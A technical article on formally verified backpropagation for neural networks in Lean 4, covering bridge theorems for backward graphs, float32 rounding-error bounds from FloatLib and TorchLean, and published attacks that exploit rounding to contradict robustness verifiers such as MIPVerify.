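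(backward(x, v))ᵢ = Σⱼ (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ) vⱼ

A vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, multiplies a vector by a layer's Jacobian. Passing a vector backwards this way takes much less computation than multiplying whole Jacobians together. For layers with 512 inputs and outputs, multiplying two Jacobians takes about 134 million multiplications, whereas multiplying a vector by one Jacobian takes about 262,000.

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* packages the backward function with a proof that it is right. With slightly changed names, the definition is:

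```lean
structure HasVJP {m n : Nat} (f : Vec m → Vec n) where
  backward : Vec m → Vec n → Vec m
  correct : ∀ x v i,
    backward x v i = ∑ j, pdiv f x i j * v j
```

Koonce uses Mathlib's derivative to define `pdiv f x i j`, the partial derivative of output j with respect to input i. Constructing a `HasVJP` for a layer requires both the function and the proof.

In a dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all inputs plus a bias:

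fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ

The derivative of output j with respect to input i is Wᵢⱼ, so the VJP is the matrix product Wv. The first index of W runs over inputs here, unlike in the digit classifier above. The book's prose also puts outputs first when it introduces the MNIST classifier with a 10 × 784 matrix, but its Lean code for backward passes puts inputs first.

### Backward graphs and bridge theorems

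The graphics card does not run the Lean function `backward`. It runs a program compiled from generated text, and Lean cannot prove anything about what that text computes until someone defines its meaning. Koonce therefore represents each backward pass as a value of a small datatype. Three of its constructors are enough for dense layers and ReLU:

```lean
inductive Back (k : Nat) : Nat → Type where
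  | cotangent : Back k k
  | dotGeneral {m n : Nat} (A : Mat m n) :
      Back k n → Back k m
  | selectPos {n : Nat} (x : Vec n) :
      Back k n → Back k n
```

A value of type `Back k m` is a graph that takes a gradient vector of length k and returns one of length m. `cotangent` stands for the incoming vector. `dotGeneral` multiplies by a matrix, and `selectPos` keeps the entries at positions where x is positive and sets the others to zero. Other constructors handle batch normalization and connections that skip layers.

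Koonce defines the denotation of such a graph constructor by constructor:

⟦cotangent⟧ v = v

⟦dotGeneral A e⟧ v = A(⟦e⟧ v)

(⟦selectPos x e⟧ v)ᵢ = (⟦e⟧ v)ᵢ if xᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The backward graph of a dense layer is `dotGeneral W cotangent`, which the function `emitDenseBack` constructs. A bridge theorem proves that the graph denotes the layer's proved backward function:

```lean
theorem dense_back_bridge (W : Mat m n) (b : Vec n)
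    (x : Vec m) (v : Vec n) :
    (emitDenseBack W).denote v
      = (dense_has_vjp W b).backward x v := rfl
```

The whole proof is `rfl`, which works because both sides unfold to Wv and are therefore equal by definition. The theorem is still useful, because it would fail if the graph contained the wrong matrix. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let v = (1, 0). Then Wv = (1, 3), but a graph that used the transpose of W would give (1, 2). Both results have length 2, so the type checker would accept either graph, but `rfl` would not prove the bridge theorem for the transposed one.

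The `correct` field of `dense_has_vjp` contains the harder part of the argument for a dense layer, the proof that Wv follows from the derivative.

### ReLU at zero

For ReLU, Koonce divides the work the other way round. He defines `backward` directly as the sum of partial derivatives times v, so `correct` holds by definition and the bridge theorem has to do the calculus. The generated program passes on vᵢ if xᵢ > 0 and passes on 0 otherwise. The theorem proves that this equals the VJP under one condition:

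xₖ ≠ 0 for every k

The numbers xₖ are the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLU. The condition covers all of them, even in the equation for a single position i, because `pdiv` differentiates the layer as one function of a vector. If even one pre-activation is 0, that function has no derivative at that point, and Mathlib's default value of 0 applies to every position.

For x = (0, 5) and v = (1, 1), the program returns (0, 1), as PyTorch and JAX would. The VJP in Lean is (0, 0), although nothing is unusual about the second position. The theorem does not cover such inputs. The program behaves as intended there, but its result comes from a convention, not a derivative. The condition has to be stronger in float32 because a rounding error can push a small pre-activation across zero.

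Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and its bridge theorem requires that no two values tie for the largest. Smooth operations, such as softmax and the GELU activation, need no such condition. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* describes the excluded points as a set of measure zero, meaning that an input drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never hit one.

Ties are rare in a single max-pooling layer with freely varying inputs, but they can be common inside a network. If max-pooling follows a ReLU, and all four values in a window are negative before the ReLU, they become four zeros, which tie. Small changes to the image leave the tie in place, so whole regions of images are affected. The combined gradient is still correct here, because the ReLU's backward step sets whatever gradient the pooling layer passes back to zero. But a network theorem that requires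 the pooling layer's inputs to have no ties does not cover these images.

### Composing layers

To build the backward graph of a network, Koonce replaces the `cotangent` leaf of one layer's graph with the graph of the layer after it. Write e[g] for the graph e with its leaf replaced by g. The substitution lemma is then

⟦e[g]⟧ v = ⟦e⟧(⟦g⟧ v)

The proof is by induction over e. If e is only the leaf, both sides are ⟦g⟧ v. Every other constructor applies the same operation to both sides, so equality for the smaller graph gives equality for the larger one.

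Consider a network with a dense layer W, a ReLU and a second dense layer U with one output. Its backward graph is

```lean
dotGeneral W (selectPos z (dotGeneral U cotangent))
```

where z holds the pre-activations. Use the matrix W from above, the input x = (1, 1) and the bias (0, −7). The first layer gives z = (4, −1). Let U have the entries 2 and 5, and let the incoming gradient be 1. The graph computes:

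- `dotGeneral U` gives (2, 5).
- `selectPos z` gives (2, 0), because the second pre-activation is negative.
- `dotGeneral W` gives (2, 6).

A direct calculation gives the same result. Near this input, the second hidden value stays at 0, so the output is 2(x₁ + 3x₂), with derivatives 2 and 6.

The chain rule combines the layers' proved VJPs in the same way. A bridge theorem for the whole network follows from the bridges for its layers, provided the conditions at each ReLU hold. The book's three-layer digit classifier combines five bridges, one for each of its three dense layers and two ReLUs. The theorems for individual operations hold for any size, so larger networks can reuse them. The project now covers ResNet-34, a vision transformer and several other image models.

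Training also needs derivatives for the weights. In a dense layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is xᵢvⱼ, and plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it from Wᵢⱼ. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* reports that, for every network in the book's main chapters, the generated program's weight-update operations also denote the proved update step.

### From the graph to StableHLO

A function called the printer goes through the graph and writes one or more lines of StableHLO for each node. StableHLO is a text format for passing computation graphs to machine-learning compilers. For a 2 × 2 dense layer and a single image, `dotGeneral W cotangent` could become:

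```mlir
%g = stablehlo.dot_general %W, %v,
       contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
     : (tensor<2x2xf32>, tensor<2xf32>) -> tensor<2xf32>
```

StableHLO counts dimensions from 0, so `[1] x [0]` means the program multiplies and sums along the second dimension of W and the only dimension of v, which gives Wv. The label `f32` means the numbers are float32. For `selectPos`, the printer writes a comparison with zero followed by a `select` operation.

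If the printer wrote `[0] x [0]` instead, the program would multiply by the transpose and return (1, 2) where the correct answer is (1, 3). The shapes would still match, the compiler would accept the text, and the bridge theorem would remain true, because it is about the graph, not the text. Koonce therefore also runs the compiled code and compares its results with independent calculations.

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* separates what Lean proves from what holds by construction and what the user has to trust. For the dense layer, the division looks like this:

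| Claim | Status | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wv is the layer's VJP over the real numbers | Proved | The Lean definition is not the layer that someone intended |
| The graph denotes Wv | Proved | None, given the definitions |
| The text comes from this graph | By construction | Someone edits the text afterwards |
| The text means what the graph denotes | Trusted | The printer writes the wrong dimension |
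| The compiler preserves that meaning | Trusted | The compiler has a bug |
| Float32 arithmetic stays close to the real result | Trusted, apart from some conditional bounds | Rounding errors grow too large |

The "by construction" guarantee only prevents the proof and the generator from becoming inconsistent as people change them, which could happen when Koonce maintained them separately. It does not show that the printer is correct. Proving that would require a formal definition of what StableHLO text means, and according to the book, none exists yet. The printer is small, though, and like a graph importer, it needs only one rule for each kind of node.

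The trusted compiler has changed during the project. Training now runs through XLA, which also compiles JAX programs, and Koonce keeps IREE as a second compiler for comparison.

The proofs don't cover the training loop either. It is an ordinary Lean program that loads and shuffles images, sets the size of each step and unpacks the new weights from memory. According to the earlier README, tests found a bug in the function that sets a network's initial weights. The gradient theorems could not have revealed this bug, because they hold for any weights that meet their conditions.

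### Costs and limits

This approach produces a new program rather than verifying an existing one. A company with a PyTorch or ONNX model would have to rewrite it in Lean, then either retrain it or transfer the old weights. Transferring the weights would again require matching every convention for padding, masks and the order of dimensions.

Koonce ported his larger networks from reference versions in JAX. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* reports that the networks in the main chapters have accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of the reference versions' on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. This is good evidence that the generated programs train properly, but weaker evidence that each network computes the same function as its reference version, since two networks with different padding could reach similar accuracy.

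A new operation requires a proof of its derivative, a way to represent it in the datatype, a bridge theorem and a printing rule. A developer who only combines existing operations can reuse most of this work, but someone experimenting with new kinds of layers would have to do it repeatedly.

Correct gradients also guarantee little about the outcome of training, not even that the loss falls. For the loss w² at w = 1, the exact gradient is 2. A step of 1.5 times the gradient moves w to −2 and raises the loss from 1 to 4. Koonce has a separate theorem about when a step lowers the loss, and has worked out the theorem's smoothness condition for the linear classifier.

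Correct gradients also do not determine what a network learns from its data. In one of the project's demonstrations, a classifier for plant diseases labelled 99.57% of laboratory photographs correctly but only 17.80% of photographs taken in the field. Another network recognized 98.62% of hand signs when the test images came from a random split of the data, but only 77.94% when all images of the same hand had to be on the same side of the split. A theorem about the gradients would hold in all four cases. Proving that a trained classifier tolerates small changes to an image still requires analysing the weights that training produced.

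## Bounding the rounding error between real numbers and float32

The proof about the digit classifier gives a margin m between two exact scores, but the deployed program compares rounded scores. Whether it reaches the same decision depends on how much rounding can change each score. Numerical analysts have a standard bound on this change, and several Lean projects now prove versions of it and connect them to the bits that a processor handles.

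### A single rounding

Write rnd(x) for the float32 number nearest to a real number x. IEEE 754 requires an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root to return the exact result, rounded once. The standard model limits the error of that rounding:

|rnd(x) − x| ≤ u|x|, with u = 2^-24

The unit roundoff u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Float32 rounds the sum 2²⁴ + 1 down by 1, which is close to the maximum error the model allows for this sum, 1 + 2⁻²⁴.

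The model applies when x is 0 or when |x| lies between 2^-126 and the largest float32 number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Anything much larger overflows to infinity. When |x| is below 2^-126, float32 numbers have a constant spacing of 2^-149, so the error is at most 2^-150, but it can be as large as x itself. For example, 2^-150 rounds to 0.

Addition does not have this problem at the lower end of the range. Every float32 number is a whole multiple of 2^-149, so the sum of any two is as well, and float32 can represent that sum exactly if its magnitude is below 2^-126. Products that small can lose accuracy, and so can sums on systems that replace very small results with zero.

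*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a Lean library of verified floating-point arithmetic, contains proofs of both bounds for binary formats of any precision. The relative bound assumes the lower limit on |x|, but the absolute bound, which is half the spacing between neighbouring numbers, does not.

### The error of a dot product

A score is a dot product, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The program rounds every product and every partial sum, and each rounding multiplies the exact result by some factor 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ u. If it adds three terms from left to right, it computes

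ŝ = [(w₁x₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂x₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₄) + w₃x₃(1 + δ₃)](1 + δ₅)

The first term has three rounding factors and the last has two. Adding the terms in another order would distribute the factors differently, but summing n terms takes only n − 1 additions. Each term therefore gets at most n − 1 factors from the additions and one from rounding its own product, for a maximum of n in any order.

If nu < 1, a product of at most n such factors differs from 1 by at most

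γₙ = nu/(1 − nu)

The smallest possible product is (1 − u)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nu by Bernoulli's inequality. The largest is (1 + u)ⁿ. Since (1 + u)(1 − u) < 1, this is at most 1/(1 − u)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(1 − nu) = 1 + γₙ. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

The bound holds whether a GPU adds the terms one by one, in blocks or as a tree. It also holds if the compiler fuses multiplications with additions, because a fused operation rounds once instead of twice. The bound requires that nothing overflows. If a product underflows, the bound needs an extra term on the order of 2^-150 per product.

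The right-hand side contains the absolute values of the terms rather than the value of their sum. When large positive and negative terms cancel, the error can exceed the sum itself, so the bound guarantees nothing about the relative error of a score near zero. This matters little for a classifier, because its decision depends only on the difference between two scores.

### The digit classifier's margin

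The classifier has n = 64, so nu = 2^-18 and γ₆₄ is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Its weights and brightness values have size at most 1, so Σ|wᵢxᵢ| is at most 64. Each computed score is therefore within

ε = 64 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

of the exact one. In the worst case, rounding lowers the score for 3 by ε and raises the score for 8 by ε:

ŝ₃(x) − ŝ₈(x) ≥ s₃(x) − s₈(x) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε

If m is larger than about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, the deployed classifier also prefers 3 to 8 for every float32 image in R. If m is smaller, it may still do so, but this argument doesn't prove it, and an attacker could look for an image where rounding reverses the decision.

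The input can contain rounding errors too. When a program divides pixel values by 255, rounding changes each brightness by at most 2^-25, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Proving the margin for pixel changes of 0.02 + 2^-25 instead of 0.02 covers this error, and the requirement is only slightly stricter.

The same bound gets worse quickly for longer sums. With weights and inputs still at most 1, it grows roughly with the square of n, because a longer sum has both more roundings per term and more terms:

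| Terms | Error per score, any order | Margin needed, any order | Error per score, balanced tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 784 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0032 |

A balanced tree adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. With 4,096 terms, each term passes through only 12 additions instead of up to 4,095, so the bound on the rounding error is much smaller. A developer could safely use this bound after proving that the GPU kernel adds in this way, but would otherwise need the larger bound that holds for any order.

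The precision of the running total matters even more. If a program rounded every product and partial sum to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, u would be 2^-8 and the error bound for 64 terms would be about 21. Two programs that store the same weights can have very different errors if one adds in a shorter format, so in FloatLib, George and colleagues treat the format of the running total as part of the specification.

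### Transferring a property to the computed result

The classifier argument works for any property that holds with room to spare. With spec and impl as before, now for several outputs at once, and S the set of acceptable outputs, the general statement could look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem transfer {X : Type} {n : Nat} {D : Set X}
    {S : Set (Fin n → ℝ)} {spec impl : X → Fin n → ℝ} {ε : ℝ}
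    (slack : ∀ x ∈ D, ∀ y,
      (∀ i, |y i - spec x i| ≤ ε) → y ∈ S)
    (close : ∀ x ∈ D, ∀ i, |impl x i - spec x i| ≤ ε) :
    ∀ x ∈ D, impl x ∈ S :=
  fun x hx => slack x hx (impl x) (close x hx)
```

The hypothesis `slack` requires every output vector within ε of the exact one to be acceptable. A verifier that works over the real numbers can prove this. The hypothesis `close` limits the rounding error. The one-line proof applies `slack` to `close`.

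For the digit classifier, S is the set of score vectors in which the entry for 3 exceeds the entry for 8, and `slack` holds when the margin between them in real arithmetic is larger than 2ε. A property such as "the output is exactly 0" has no slack and does not transfer to float32 unless ε is 0.

TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes the same step for intervals, where a verifier widens each interval at both ends by the rounding error. TorchLean has theorems of this kind, and error bounds for linear layers and for small networks of common types.

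### Rounding on the reals and float32 bits

The function rnd maps real numbers to real numbers, but a processor works on patterns of 32 bits. TorchLean has a model of float32 for each. FP32 rounds exact results and suits error bounds, since a proof can use Mathlib's theorems about inequalities between real numbers. IEEE32Exec works at the bit level and handles special values such as NaN, according to TorchLean's *NN.Floats.FP32.Core*.

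IEEE32Exec represents a float32 number as a 32-bit unsigned integer. The number 1, for example, is the integer 1,065,353,216. The model includes infinities, NaNs and the two float32 zeros, +0 and −0, and Lean can execute it. A function `toReal` gives the real value of a finite bit pattern. For addition, written ⊕ on bit patterns, the theorem that connects the two models has the form

toReal(x ⊕ y) = rnd(toReal(x) + toReal(y))

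whenever the inputs and the result are finite. The condition is necessary. The real sum of 2^127 and 2^127 is 2^128, but the bit-level operation returns infinity. George and colleagues prove such equations for the core operations and extend them to whole expressions.

For the digit classifier, no partial sum gets much above 64, so nothing can overflow and the results could be chained together. The bit-level program equals the rounded computation on the reals, the dot-product bound compares the rounded computation with the exact one, and the transfer lemma carries over the decision. The chain ends at Lean's definition of the bits. Applying it to a GPU requires the separate assumption that the GPU produces the same bits.

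Rounding can also invalidate the verifier's own intervals. Suppose the verifier adds the intervals [1, 1] and [2^-24, 2^-24] in ordinary float32. The exact sum, 1 + 2^-24, lies halfway between the float32 numbers 1 and 1 + 2^-23, and both endpoints round to 1. The resulting interval [1, 1] does not contain the exact sum. TorchLean avoids this by rounding lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, which gives [1, 1 + 2^-23].

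### FloatLib

FloatLib (September 2026) extends this work from float32 to many formats and to faster implementations. Its counterpart to TorchLean's connecting theorem covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and fused multiply-add in formats of any width that follow the IEEE conventions. Related theorems cover division and square root.

Each theorem about real values has to state which numbers are finite, because FloatLib's translation from floats to reals assigns the value 0 to infinities and NaNs. Without that condition, a theorem might imply that a score is 0, and so satisfies some bound, when the program returned NaN. Mathlib's convention of assigning 0 to missing derivatives can mislead in the same way.

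A fused multiply-add computes ax + b with one rounding. In a custom format with 16 significant bits, George and colleagues take a = 1 + 2^-9, x = 1 − 2^-9 and b = −1. The exact product is 1 − 2^-18. Numbers just below 1 are 2^-16 apart in this format, so a separate multiplication rounds the product to 1, and adding b gives 0. The fused operation returns the exact result, −2^-18.

The same thing happens in float32 with 2^-13 in place of 2^-9, and the results are 0 and −2^-26. A compiler that fuses the operations changes whether the result is negative. Both programs satisfy the dot-product bound, but a proof that they return the same bits would fail.

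Besides numerical theorems, FloatLib has refinement theorems. The simplest way to add two floats is to compute the exact sum and round it, but this can involve very long integers. FloatLib therefore has several faster implementations, each packaged with a proof. Slightly simplified, the package is:

```lean
structure Certified {α : Type} (spec : α) where
  run : α
  run_eq_spec : run = spec
```

Here `spec` is the reference operation and `run` is the fast one. The proof that they are equal covers every input, including NaNs and infinities. For an operation on two 8-bit numbers, `run` can be a table with an entry for each of the 65,536 input pairs. For larger formats, `run` works on machine words. A planner picks the implementation with the best estimated performance. Every implementation equals `spec`, so a theorem about rounding error holds whichever one the planner picks.

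Such proofs have to deal with small details of rounding. A fast implementation may discard low bits early and set the last bit it keeps to 1 if any discarded bit was 1. Suppose it has to round 5/4, which should give 1. It first halves 5, keeps the 2, and changes it to 3 to mark the loss. It then rounds 3/2, a tie, to the even number 2 instead of 1. George and colleagues prove that the shortcut is safe if the final rounding still has at least two bits to remove.

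They also found a related bug in SoftPosit, a library for an alternative number format called posits. In one operation, the library overwrites its record of lost bits, so it treats a number just above a tie as a tie.

Refinement proofs show that the fast code matches the reference operation, but someone could have misread the IEEE standard when defining that operation. FloatLib's developers therefore compared it with independent software. They found no difference in the results or the five status flags, such as overflow, in 102,454,320 evaluations from the TestFloat suite. For NaNs, they compared only the kind of NaN.

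Fused multiply-adds account for 95.78% of these evaluations, which leaves about 4.3 million for all other operations. Float32 addition has 2^64 pairs of inputs, so the tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They are still good evidence, because TestFloat focuses on difficult cases and a misread rule would probably affect many of them.

### Lean's own floating-point types

A program written in Lean normally uses the built-in types `Float` and `Float32`, not FloatLib's. An earlier version of The Lean Language Reference called them opaque because Lean's logic did not define them. The developers of Flean, an earlier formalization of floating-point numbers, planned to connect it to `Float` by declaring axioms. The TorchLean paper by George and colleagues also calls the built-in types opaque, but that description is now out of date.

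FloatLib's paper cites Lean 4.34.0, the version the library uses, but the release notes for both versions show that the logical model arrived in 4.33.0. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists only additions to the model, such as names for NaN and infinity and signed-integer conversions that use it.

In the model, a `Float32` is a 32-bit unsigned integer together with a proof that its bits form a valid pattern. Each operation splits the integer into sign, exponent and significant digits, computes a rounded result, and packs it up again. The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* shows which operations have such a definition:

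| Operation | Status in Lean's logic |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root | Defined |
| Negation and absolute value | Defined |
| Exponential, logarithm, powers, tanh, trigonometry | Opaque |
| Rounding to a whole number | Opaque |
| Conversion between `Float` and `Float32` | Opaque |
| The machine instructions that do the arithmetic | Outside the logic, tested against the model |

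ReLU also needs comparisons. According to The Lean Language Reference, comparison has used the model since version 4.33.0, so the manual's entries for comparisons, which still describe them as opaque, appear to be out of date.

Lean's logic therefore covers a network of dense layers and ReLUs, but not one with softmax or tanh. It also does not cover a program that adds in 64-bit precision and converts the total to float32, because it does not define the rounding in that conversion.

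The exponential is missing because IEEE 754 does not specify how to implement it, as TorchLean's *NN.Floats.IEEEExec.Exec32* notes, and results vary between mathematics libraries. The same problem affects proofs about GPU kernels. TorchLean has its own implementations of a few such functions and may pass the rest to Lean's 64-bit floats. FloatLib can also compute the exponential in IEEE formats, but has no proof that the result is correctly rounded.

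Users can still prove statements about opaque functions with the tactic `native_decide`, which runs compiled code. The manual includes such a proof that the computed sine of 0 equals 0, and an axiom audit of the proof lists an extra axiom that Lean created for it.

Lean's developers suggest developing a numerical library separately and proving its operations equivalent to the model's, and they advise against building the library on the model itself. FloatLib has such proofs for adding and subtracting finite numbers, for taking square roots and for creating floats from integers. A dot product in `Float32` would also need a proof for multiplication, which George and colleagues do not list.

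### Proved and measured errors for a digit network

Koonce's lean4-mlir project applies the standard model to a whole network, an MNIST digit classifier with layers of 784, 512, 512 and 10 numbers. *On Verification*, an appendix to Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4, explains that the theorems avoid new axioms by taking the rounding bound as a hypothesis, where rnd can be any function with |rnd(x) − x| ≤ u|x|. An axiom audit therefore still lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

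The hypothesis sets no limit on the size of x, but float32 satisfies it only in the normal range. Koonce leaves very small numbers as an open problem. Strictly, the theorems describe numbers with 24 significant bits and an unlimited exponent. They apply to an actual float32 run if no intermediate result overflows or underflows.

A second hypothesis bounds the relative error of the exponential in softmax. Koonce estimates that bound by comparing results with JAX, so this part of the guarantee depends on measurements.

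ReLU does not round its output, so it adds no error to the scores. The backward pass, however, now requires the absolute value of each pre-activation to exceed the accumulated rounding error, not just to be nonzero.

Koonce then evaluated the bounds for a network that reached 97.8% accuracy after 12 passes through the training data. All its weights had size at most 0.52, and the theorems allow up to 0.6. To measure the actual errors, a script ran the same training steps in 32-bit and in 64-bit precision:

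| Quantity | Proved bound on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a digit | 5,100 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to a score | 0.021 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weight in the last layer after one training step | 1.25 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ReLU inputs with the wrong sign | None, if the margins hold | 0 of 29.5 million |

The bound on the scores is about 300 million times the measured error. The bound on a weight is more than twice the largest weight the theorem allows. Neither bound could show that the network's decisions or its training survive rounding. The bound of 0.021 is more useful, but it cannot follow from the bound of 5,100, because a shift of that size could turn any set of probabilities into almost any other. It appears to depend on a further hypothesis, that the scores drift by at most a small amount, which the script checks on real training runs.

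The measurements also don't show how far two complete training runs would drift apart, because the two versions start each training step from the same weights, as in the theorems. The images were ordinary, so finding zero wrong signs in 29.5 million is strong evidence that such flips are rare in normal training, but weaker evidence about images chosen to cause them.

### Why the proved bound is so large

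A rough calculation, which ignores the biases, comes close to the figure of 5,100. If every pixel is 1 and every weight is 0.6, a value in the first hidden layer can reach 784 × 0.6, or about 470, and its rounding error is at most γ₇₈₄ × 470, or about 0.022. The next layer adds 512 such values, again with weights of 0.6, so it can multiply both the values and their errors by about 307. It also adds rounding errors of its own:

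| Layer | Largest possible value | Error passed on | New error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 470 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Second hidden layer | 145,000 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Scores | 44 million | 3,400 | 1,400 | 4,800 |

No trained classifier behaves like this. If all its weights were 0.6, it would give every digit the same score. Real weights have both signs and most are much smaller than the largest, so real activations stay small. The calculation also assumes that every rounding error has the maximum size and the same sign, but in practice many cancel. Each further layer of this width would multiply the bound by at least 307, so for deep networks the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

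Koonce sees this gap as a reason to compute certificates for particular runs after they finish. For the digit classifier, such a certificate would bound the error using the actual value of Σ|wᵢxᵢ| for the given image. If that sum is 3 instead of 64, the error bound falls from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The same idea works layer by layer. Suppose that, for one image, Σ|wᵢxᵢ| is at most 10 for every neuron of the MNIST network, and that the absolute weights into each neuron of the last two layers add up to at most 30. These values are made up but not extreme. The error bounds for the three layers are then about 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.43. A lead of more than 0.86 for the winning digit would guarantee that rounding does not change the answer.

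This bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the worst-case bound, though still far above the measured error. Most of the remaining gap comes from multiplying errors by absolute weights, which ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. Computing the bound takes roughly one extra pass through the network with absolute weights, but the program has to round its own results upwards or use exact fractions.

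However, a bound for one image may not hold for nearby images. To cover a region such as R, a verifier would have to use the largest activations possible anywhere in that region. The resulting bound would be looser than the bound for one image, but probably much tighter than one based only on the largest weight.

### The cost of running the bits

Lean can execute IEEE32Exec, so one might run a network in that model instead of bounding the difference between its results and the GPU's. In TorchLean, George and colleagues tried this on a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system. One stage of training searches for states where a stability condition fails and corrects the network there. This stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

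The ratio reflects more than the slowdown from bit-level arithmetic. PyTorch uses heavily optimized routines for whole arrays, while TorchLean's tensors are functions, which are convenient for proofs but slow to evaluate. TorchLean also computed a guaranteed bound on the loss over a small box of inputs, which may account for part of the time. The test was tiny, with networks of width 100, ten candidate states and a single search step, so the ratio could be quite different for a larger test.

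The two runs also started from the same weights, but nine of the ten candidates had a positive loss in PyTorch, compared with seven in TorchLean. Although both used float32, a different order of summation or a different implementation of tanh could lead the search to other states, so the difference does not show that either arithmetic was wrong.

FloatLib's timings better isolate the time spent on arithmetic. One float32 addition took 138.6 nanoseconds, against 22.9 in SoftFloat, a widely used C library that also does arithmetic in software but lacks FloatLib's proofs. At FloatLib's speed, the roughly 670,000 additions needed to classify one image with Koonce's network would take about 0.09 seconds, and the multiplications would add a similar order of time. That is fast enough to compare a deployed network with the bit-level model on a few thousand images, but much too slow for training.

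## How rounding can break a verified guarantee

Many neural-network verifiers never compare the margin they prove with the deployed network's rounding error. Researchers have found inputs for which the running program's output contradicts the verifier's result.

### A sum whose sign depends on its order

Take a classifier with a single output that answers "3" if the output is positive and "8" if it is negative. For some image, the output is a sum of five terms, with t = 2^-24:

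1 + t + t − 1 − t

The exact sum is t, so the answer should be 3. In float32, however, 1 + t rounds to 1, and the result depends on the order of addition:

| Order of addition | Float32 result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (((1 + t) + t) − 1) − t | −t | 8 |
| ((1 + t) + (t − 1)) − t | 0 | Tie |
| (((t + t) + 1) − 1) − t | t | 3 |

A single-threaded program might add from left to right, as in the top row. A GPU that adds in pairs might follow the middle row. A proof that the exact output is positive would be correct, but two of these three programs would not return 3.

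The margin in this example is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. To exploit rounding, an attacker needs an input with a tiny margin or a network with unusually large rounding errors.

### Counterexamples for trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs with tiny margins. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, so it should either prove an image robust or return a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimization problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in 64-bit floating point.

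The networks had two convolutional and two dense layers. Jia and Rinard trained them to resist attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The permitted pixel changes were 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR10, and the networks were provably robust on 94.63% and 44.73% of test images. The attack then had three steps:

1. Dim a certified image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
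2. Use MIPVerify to find a permitted change to the dimmed image that brings the margin as close to 0 as possible.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of the resulting image, and keep those that lower the margin in the deployed program.

The changes in the last step barely affect the exact scores, but they alter how the sums round. Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the label although MIPVerify had ruled this out:

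| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix product | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix product | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix product | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often.

The 238 unsuccessful cases are weak evidence of safety. Jia and Rinard attribute them to the second step, which produced images whose margins were still too large because MIPVerify ran out of time or its arithmetic differed from the program's. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin in the deployed program was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, the program already gave the wrong label before the random changes.

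These were ordinary trained networks with standard limits on pixel changes, but the starting images were unusually close to losing their certificates. Someone who certifies unaltered photographs would rarely encounter such an image, though an attacker who can choose the inputs could create one deliberately.

### Errors in the verifier and errors in the network

Gurobi and PyTorch both round, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The choice of remedy depends on which one caused the error. If the verifier's arithmetic is wrong, its guarantee may be false even for the real-valued network, whereas if only the deployed network rounds, the guarantee can hold for the real-valued network but fail for the program.

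*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) gives some evidence of errors in verifiers. It presents JET, a GPU solver that rounds the ends of its intervals outwards, and compares it with other verifiers on nine networks from the SAT-ReLU benchmark. The comparison was run with the routines that search for counterexamples before the main proof attempt turned off. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported that two of the networks had no counterexample. The GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, made the same mistake on both. PyRAT's CPU version rounds safely, but the GPU version cannot control the direction of rounding in PyTorch.

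SAT-ReLU is unusually sensitive to small errors in a verifier's bounds. Each network encodes a logical formula, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Only inputs made of zeros and ones can be counterexamples, and every other input makes one of the outputs positive. That output must be exactly 0 at a counterexample, so even a tiny error can exclude the counterexample. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the wrong answers, but their test does not rule out ordinary programming errors.

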